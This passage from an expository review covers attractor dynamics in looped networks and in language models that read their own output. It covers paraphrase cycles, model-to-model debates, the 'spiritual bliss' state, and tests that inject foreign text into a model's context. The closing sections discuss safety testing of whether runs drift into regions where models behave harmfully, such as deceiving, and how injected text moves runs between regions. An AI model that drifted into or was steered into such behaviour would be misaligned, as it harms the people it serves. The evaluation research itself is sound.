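The last two rows help distinguish the causes of failure. On Sudoku, extra starts removed nearly all the remaining errors, so a correct attractor almost always existed and the single run had missed it. On the mazes, extra starts removed only about a third of the errors. For the mazes still unsolved, the correct answer may have a tiny basin or may not be an attractor.

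The method also needs questions with a single right answer. Training was unstable on an older set of mazes, where many mazes had several equally short paths but only one counted as correct. Maze-Unique avoids this problem because each maze has just one shortest path.

*Flow Reasoning Models* (Helbling, Bryutkin and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that turns random noise into a solution and receives its own previous guess as an extra input. In ordinary training, that guess comes from a single pass. In use, it comes from many passes, so it can contain errors that the model never learned to correct, and the model can become increasingly confident in a false solution. *Fixed-point forcing* instead takes the guess from a run of several passes during training. Averaged over three training runs, this raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 32.6% to 99.2%, with the same network and loss.

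In *Solve the Loop*, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) return to solving for the fixed point. In their *Attractor Models*, a Transformer proposes an answer $y_0$, and a smaller network refines it by applying $y \leftarrow g(y;\,y_0)$ until the relative change falls below a set limit. The proposal is both the starting state and the constant input. A version with 27 million parameters reached 91.4% on Sudoku-Extreme and 93.1% on Maze-Hard.

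During training, the proposals moved closer to the fixed point, until Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad could remove the refinement step with little loss of accuracy. Removing it saves computation, but refinement changes little by then, so it probably corrects few wrong proposals. The solver also does not guarantee that the fixed point it finds is an attractor. It combines several past steps to reach a fixed point faster, and this can lead it to an unstable one. For example, with the rule $z \leftarrow 1 - 2z$, it finds the fixed point at ⅓ immediately, although repeating the rule moves the state away from that point.

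### Language models with a loop inside

Looped language models use the same idea for text. Before predicting each token (a word or part of a word), they run a block of Transformer layers several times over their internal states. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four such models for 128 loops on 256 school maths problems. The internal states settled quickly in Huginn-0125, Parcae and a Llama model converted to use a loop, but kept drifting in Ouro.

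Even in a model that has settled, the state changes from layer to layer. Suppose a loop has two layers, one that maps $z$ to $z/2 + 1$ and one that maps $z$ to $z/2$. The state settles at 2/3 before the first layer and 4/3 after it. Blayney and colleagues prove that, for any number of layers, once the loop as a whole reaches a fixed point, the state after each layer is the same on every loop, so the state repeats the same closed path.

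A few tokens never settle, and the prompt affects how many. In Huginn-0125, about 0.02% of tokens failed to settle without a system prompt. A long prompt describing the model's personality raised this to 0.14%, and most of these tokens went into repeating orbits. Padding of the same length gave only 0.05%, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. The exact rates depend on thresholds that Blayney and colleagues set by hand, but the long prompt consistently raised the rate. The prompt is part of the constant input, so here the input changes where the state ends up.

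The three models that settled receive the question again on every loop, while Ouro receives it only as its starting state. If Ouro's loop contracted to a single attractor, its state would eventually stop depending on the question. But this difference may not fully explain Ouro's drift, because untrained networks with Ouro's arrangement of normalization layers were unstable even when they received the question on every loop.

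Blayney and colleagues also trained small Parcae-style models that differed in one number, $\rho$, which sets how much of the state carries over directly to the next loop. Training used at most 16 loops. At $\rho = 0.25$, the models stayed stable for up to 128 loops. At $\rho = 1$, the state kept growing and predictions got worse beyond 16 loops.

### Running the loop past its training length

The drift in Ouro reduces its accuracy. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, tested a version with 1.4 billion parameters, trained with four loops, on five sets of maths problems. They also fine-tuned it in two ways, one of which penalized an estimate of the Jacobian's largest eigenvalue and varied the number of loops. The average accuracies were:

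| Version | 2 loops | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 67.4% | 55.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.3% | 70.5% | 53.0% |
| Fine-tuning for stability | 66.9% | 74.2% | 65.6% |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the stability training halved the drop between four and eight loops but did not remove it, even though the training included runs of up to 16 loops. A small network trained with the same method stayed at 100% accuracy on four-digit addition however long it ran.

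Without this method, small networks failed at addition in two ways, depending on where they normalized their activity. The state either grew and drifted away, or stayed bounded but settled at an attractor that gave wrong answers. These networks had learned to reach the right answer after a set number of loops but not to stay at it, much like a cellular automaton trained without a pool.

### Oscillations that delay settling

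A state can also take a long time to settle after the answer is ready. In *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, Park and Rusch (2026) studied HRM and the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model, which stops when its state stops changing. Close to a solution, HRM's state spirals inwards, while the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model's state flips from one side of the solution to the other.

If such an oscillation shrinks by a factor $r$ per step, and everything else shrinks faster, the oscillation determines how long settling takes. A thousandfold reduction takes about 31 steps at $r = 0.8$ but 342 at $r = 0.98$. Park and Rusch prove that the oscillation can also make the parts of the state it drives settle at this slow rate.

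They tested this by halving or removing the oscillating part once, near a solution, then letting the model continue as usual. The Jacobian at the solution predicted how much sooner the state would settle, and the decoded answer did not change. But when they kept suppressing the oscillation in the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model before its answer had stabilized, accuracy fell. Oscillation can therefore be useful early in a run and only cause delay later.

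A stopping rule that waits for the state to stop changing may waste many steps, or reject a correct answer because the state is still oscillating slightly. Park and Rusch propose a model in which rotating each token's state doesn't change the answer, so the state can keep rotating after the answer has settled. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists as an open problem whether any orbits in looped models carry out useful computation.

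### A target that keeps moving

The Continuous Thought Machine, the image classifier whose state follows one step behind a moving fixed point, also receives a constant input. The fixed point moves because the model's memory of its past activity changes what the update rule does at each of the 50 steps. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* finds the fixed points by freezing the memory at one step and repeating that step's update.

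The repeated update converged in 3,055 of 3,072 cases. The largest eigenvalue at the fixed points was typically about 0.15 in absolute value. This explains the lag, because each update removes most of the distance to the current target before the target changes.

About 77% of the target's squared motion was the same for every image, so most of the path depends little on the image. Information about the image appears early. A simple classifier trained to choose among 50 categories identified the right one from the first fixed point 82% of the time.

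At the frozen steps, each of the 3,456 restarts from other states led to the same fixed point as before. The model still classified only 72% of images correctly. Its errors therefore don't seem to come from competing attractors within a step, and restarting the state there would not correct them.

### When convergence is evidence of a correct answer

Huang and colleagues give conditions under which a small final movement does guarantee a correct answer. Suppose the update contracts by a factor $L < 1$ around a fixed point $z^*$. Then

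$$\|z - z^*\| \le \frac{\|f(z;x) - z\|}{1 - L},$$

so a state that barely moves must be close to $z^*$. If $z^*$ decodes to the correct answer with some margin, states close enough to it do too. But the argument assumes that $z^*$ is correct. The bound also holds around −3 in the square-root example.

Whether convergence is useful evidence therefore depends on the particular trained model. Helbling and colleagues measured how well the size of the last change separates right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On Sudoku-Extreme, the score was 0.50 with ordinary training and 1.00 with fixed-point forcing. But with fewer than ten wrong final answers per 1,000 puzzles, the perfect score is weak evidence about the rare false solutions that may remain. False solutions could also be more common on harder or unfamiliar puzzles.

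Running the model from several starting states can expose a false solution if the runs disagree. Huang and colleagues found that for a model trained with their method, choosing the run that converged best worked at least as well as taking a majority vote. For the baseline model, choosing that run could do worse than a vote because some runs converged firmly on false solutions.

Agreement between runs doesn't prove that an answer is correct either, because a false solution can have the largest basin. Suppose the correct answer's basin contains 1% of the starting states and a false solution's basin contains the rest. With 128 random starts, there is a 72% chance that at least one finds the correct answer, but a majority vote would almost certainly choose the false one.

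A verifier, a separate check of the answer itself, solves this problem because one successful run is enough. Sudoku has a perfect verifier because each Sudoku-Extreme puzzle has only one solution, so any completed grid that keeps the original clues and breaks no rules must be correct, whether or not the state has settled. Ren and Liu used majority votes instead, so their 96.9% does not show how well HRM would do with this check. Image classification and many questions put to language models have no comparable check. For those, repeated runs can reveal disagreement, but they cannot catch a false answer that every run reaches.

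## Language models that read their own output

The looped models in the previous section feed hidden numbers back into themselves. A language model can also form a loop through its text, for example when a program uses the model's last reply as its next prompt, or when two copies of a model exchange messages. This is closed-loop operation, as in a reservoir computer that reads its own output, except that the state is text.

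Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, splits such a loop into two parts:

$$Y_t \sim P(\cdot \mid X_t), \qquad X_{t+1} = N(X_t, Y_t).$$

The model's context holds the text $X_t$, and the model draws new text $Y_t$ at random from its probabilities $P$. The software around the model then builds the next context using a rule $N$. An *append* rule adds the new text to the old, a *replace* rule keeps only the new text, and a *dialogue* rule adds the new text as a turn by one of two speakers. The same model can behave differently under each rule, so any attractor is a property of the whole loop, not of the model alone.

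### What "attractor" can mean for text

Random sampling complicates the term "attractor". If the context has a maximum length and every token always has some chance of appearing, the loop can eventually get from any text to any other. Its long-run behaviour therefore doesn't depend on where it started, so strictly it cannot have two separate attractors. But it can have groups of similar texts that it enters from many starts and rarely leaves. If the chance of leaving such a group is 0.1% per step, the loop stays there for 1,000 steps on average. About 97% of 30-step runs starting in the group would never leave it, so a test of that length could not distinguish the group from a true attractor.

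When each output is appended to the context with no length limit, the state gets longer at every step, so it never repeats exactly. Only some feature of the text can settle, such as the style of the latest reply.

Repetition alone is weak evidence of an attractor. A loop that copies its text exactly repeats it forever, but it also keeps any change someone makes to a word, so every text is a fixed point and none attracts the others. A loop that corrects spelling removes a new typo at the next step. Returning to the same state after a disturbance is good evidence of an attractor, as is convergence between runs that start from different texts.

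Some papers use the word "attractor" more loosely. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) suggests an "attractor dynamic" because GPT, Claude and Gemini models described their state in similar ways when prompted to focus on their own processing. This similarity shows a shared tendency, but not that any of the models would return to it after a disturbance.

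### Paraphrases that alternate

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 1,000 English sentences to paraphrase. Each model then repeatedly paraphrased its own output, for 15 rounds in all. The models mostly alternated between two versions of a sentence, even though many paraphrases were possible. In one example, GPT-4o-mini called the filibuster a "safeguard", then a "protection", then a "safeguard" again.

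To measure this, Wang and colleagues compared each paraphrase with the one two rounds earlier and calculated what share of the text had to change to turn one into the other. Their score, $\tau$, is 1 minus the average of these shares, so it equals 1 if every version matches the one two rounds before. The score was 0.60 for Llama-3-70B, 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. A text that never changed would also score 1, so $\tau$ alone cannot establish a two-step cycle. Comparisons between all the rounds do establish the cycle, because even-numbered paraphrases resembled each other more than they resembled the odd-numbered ones.

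The two-step cycle probably occurs because paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a natural paraphrase of A, then A is usually a natural paraphrase of B. Other reversible tasks, such as translating a text back and forth, gave similar cycles, with scores from 0.65 to 0.87. When the prompt also included the previous version and asked for something different from both, the cycle had three steps, which fits this explanation.

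The cycles were hard to break. They survived random switching between four prompts and between four models. A higher temperature, which makes sampling more random, increased the differences between versions but left the two-step pattern in place until the text became nonsense. Other changes had these effects on longer texts:

| Change | $\tau$ without it | $\tau$ with it |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt that demands varied grammar | 0.80 | 0.67 |
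| Replacing words with synonyms (5% of the text per round) | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Inserting or deleting words (5%) | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Swapping words (5%) | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The pattern persisted even though the edits are real disturbances, which is decent evidence of attraction. But the experiment removed much of the randomness of ordinary use, because the model produced ten candidates in each round and only the most probable one went into the next. Picking a candidate at random weakened the cycle.

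### Debates between models

Conversations are less constrained than paraphrases. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty, usually for 20 turns. One speaker supported a proposal and the other opposed it. The speakers were either two copies of one model or two different models.

When models debated themselves, each tended to end in its own style. Examples from individual debates include:

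| Model | Typical late replies |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Comments on the conversation itself |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Short symbolic phrases, such as "Stillness shared" |
| GPT-4o mini | Mutual praise with little new content |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Near-identical versions of one template |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Slogans repeated word for word |

Ko and Geiping measured the end states with a text-embedding model, which turns each reply into 384 numbers so that similar texts lie close together. They subtracted each topic's average so that the remaining differences would mostly reflect the speaker. Repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar regions. Different models' replies still separated when neither speaker had a side to defend.

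Ko and Geiping's main measure of separation is weaker than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between a model's end points and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own end points. This score can never fall below 1, because the average squared distance from a set of points to any other point is at least as large as to the set's own centre. The fact that all eight models scored above 1 is therefore not evidence of separate regions, as Ko and Geiping take it to be. Two identical sets would score 2, and only Gemini Flash (4.08), Qwen 3.5 (2.39), Claude Haiku (2.31) and, barely, GPT-4o mini (2.05) exceed that. The score does not show that the other four are distinct, though they may be, since tightly packed end points in the nearest model can lower it.

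The end points of debates on different topics did not generally converge either. If they had, the spread across topics should have shrunk between the first and last turns, but it shrank for three models and grew for five. These models may still share a style across topics.

Pairing a model with a different partner changed where it ended up. On a scale where 0 is a model's own usual end point and 1 is its partner's, Claude Haiku moved by 0.27 on average and GPT-4.1 nano by 0.67. Claude Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation. The partner is a lasting input because it keeps talking until the end, so the debates don't show whether a model would keep its new style after the partner stopped.

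### The "spiritual bliss" conversations

The best-known conversational end state is the "spiritual bliss" attractor, which Anthropic named in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing. According to Ko and Geiping's summary, more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic messages with a very small vocabulary.

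Ko and Geiping cite a possible explanation from the writer Scott Alexander, that each copy of the model repeats the other's positive tone slightly more strongly. The unstable video denoisers amplified patterns in the same way.

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, looked for the same state in seven models. Two copies of a model exchanged 60 messages, beginning with "Hello!" and an open-ended prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified each part of the conversation by which of six phases it had reached. The last two phases, spiritual convergence and symbolic compression, counted as bliss.

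Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached these phases within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly remained in earlier phases. The state is therefore not specific to Anthropic's models, and not all Anthropic models reach it.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues argue that the state reflects the dynamics of dialogue, because models reach it from different starting points. But the starting points differed only because the models did, each with its own update rule, and every conversation began with the same greeting. A stronger test would start one model from many different conversations, or interrupt it after it reaches the state. The symbolic phrases from Claude Opus 4.5 weakly suggest that a policy debate can lead to something similar.

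### Injecting text and waiting

Kaplanski ran this kind of disturbance test on loops of GPT-4o mini. In the main experiment, the model continued a text for 30 steps under the append rule, and the software kept only the latest 12,000 characters. At step 15, the software inserted between 5 and 400 tokens from the late part of another run, because such text should resemble a different end state. Kaplanski then embedded the last 4,000 characters at each step and sorted the embeddings into 12 clusters.

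A disturbed run could end in a different cluster from its undisturbed copy by chance, so Kaplanski also compared pairs of undisturbed runs from the same starting text. 35% of these pairs ended in different clusters. With 400 injected tokens, 67% of the disturbed runs ended in a different cluster from their undisturbed copies, so the injection added about 32 percentage points. The rate passed 50% at roughly 40 injected tokens, but ordinary variation accounted for more than half of that rate.

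A real effect can be temporary. Of 200 runs that received 400 tokens, 69 changed cluster at the injection. By the last step, 32 of these (16% of all runs) were still in the new cluster, 13 had returned to the old one and 24 had moved elsewhere.

The update rule made a large difference:

| Rule | What happens to the injected text | Runs that end in a different cluster from an undisturbed copy |
|---|---|---|
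| Append | It stays until newer text pushes it out | 42% at 20 tokens, 67% at 400 |
| Replace, with the injection as the new state | It overwrites everything | Nearly all |
| Replace, with the injection visible for one step | It disappears after that step | 12–32% |
| Dialogue | It stays as part of the conversation | 70% at 20 tokens, 58% at 400 |

In the ordinary replace test, the injected text becomes the next state, so a change of cluster is weak evidence about the model. When the model read the injection but its own reply became the next state, most of the effect disappeared. The dialogue test used off-topic text, which had little effect under the append rule. More text did not produce more switching in dialogue, so much of the switching there may be ordinary divergence between conversations.

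Memory length also mattered. With a 12,000-character limit, the injected text dropped out of the context after 10 to 15 steps. When Kaplanski kept the full history, about half the runs at 400 tokens and 75–80% at 1,500 left their original cluster and stayed away. Kaplanski calls this durable escape, but the injected text was still in the context at the end and acted as a lasting input. These runs therefore don't show whether the loop would stay in its new state without that text. Deleting it partway through and continuing the run would test this.

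### Safe and unsafe regions

One proposal for safety testing applies the idea of basins to a model's behaviour. A text counts as unsafe if the model is likely to continue it with harmful behaviour, such as deception. Testers check whether runs from safe texts drift into unsafe ones, whether runs from unsafe texts recover, and which added texts move a run from one region to the other. Ideally, the safe region would attract runs from the unsafe one.

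Whole runs are worth testing because each reply becomes part of the next input. Suppose a harmful plan has 100 steps and a model carries out each with a probability of 1%. The chance of completing the plan is $10^{-200}$ if the steps are independent, but 1% if taking the first step makes all the others certain.

A simple model shows what a short test can miss. Let $p$ be the chance that a safe text leads to an unsafe one at the next step, and let $q$ be the chance of returning. In the long run, the loop spends a share $p/(p+q)$ of its time in the unsafe region. With $p = 0.1\%$ and a safe start, the chance of being in the unsafe region is:

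| Chance of returning, $q$ | After 1 step | After 30 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.9% | 43% |

A one-step test that starts from safe texts gives the same result in both cases, so testers have to start some runs from unsafe texts to estimate $q$. They also need to apply the memory rule that the model will have in use, because that rule determines how long an unsafe reply stays in the context.

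Lopez-Sola and colleagues ran a rough version of such a test by giving models harmful requests after the long conversations. Most models gave safe answers more often after a conversation than without one, and the increase was larger after conversations that reached spiritual bliss. But the blissful conversations and the others came mostly from different models, and with DeepSeek V4 Flash, a conversation about arithmetic also made harmful requests less likely to succeed. The results therefore don't show that the spiritual state itself makes a model safer.

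One objection to the proposal is that the regions depend on how researchers measure text. In Kaplanski's 400-token test, the share of lasting moves was 16% with 12 clusters, 10% with four and 39.5% with a method that sets the number of clusters automatically. Using only the latest reply instead of the last 4,000 characters raised the 12-cluster figure to 27%. In the debates, a second embedding model gave the same broad pattern, but averaging over topics before comparing the end points reversed which partner had more influence in 7 of 17 pairs. Embeddings also don't measure safety, so testers need a separate judge to label the regions, and its errors would shift the boundary between them.

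The simple model has its own weakness, because a single value of $p$ or $q$ averages over texts that have the same label but can carry very different risks. New kinds of conversation could change that average.

The methods for smaller networks offer little help with these problems. Text changes in whole tokens and the model chooses them at random, so the loop has no Jacobian whose eigenvalues could show whether a state is stable. Kaplanski instead measures whether repeated runs from the same start spread apart or draw together, but three runs per start can reveal at most two directions of spread. It is also impossible to list all the end states, because even with only 26 letters and a space, a 12,000-character context allows more than $10^{17{,}000}$ texts. Testing can find an unsafe region that a model rarely leaves, but it cannot rule out others.
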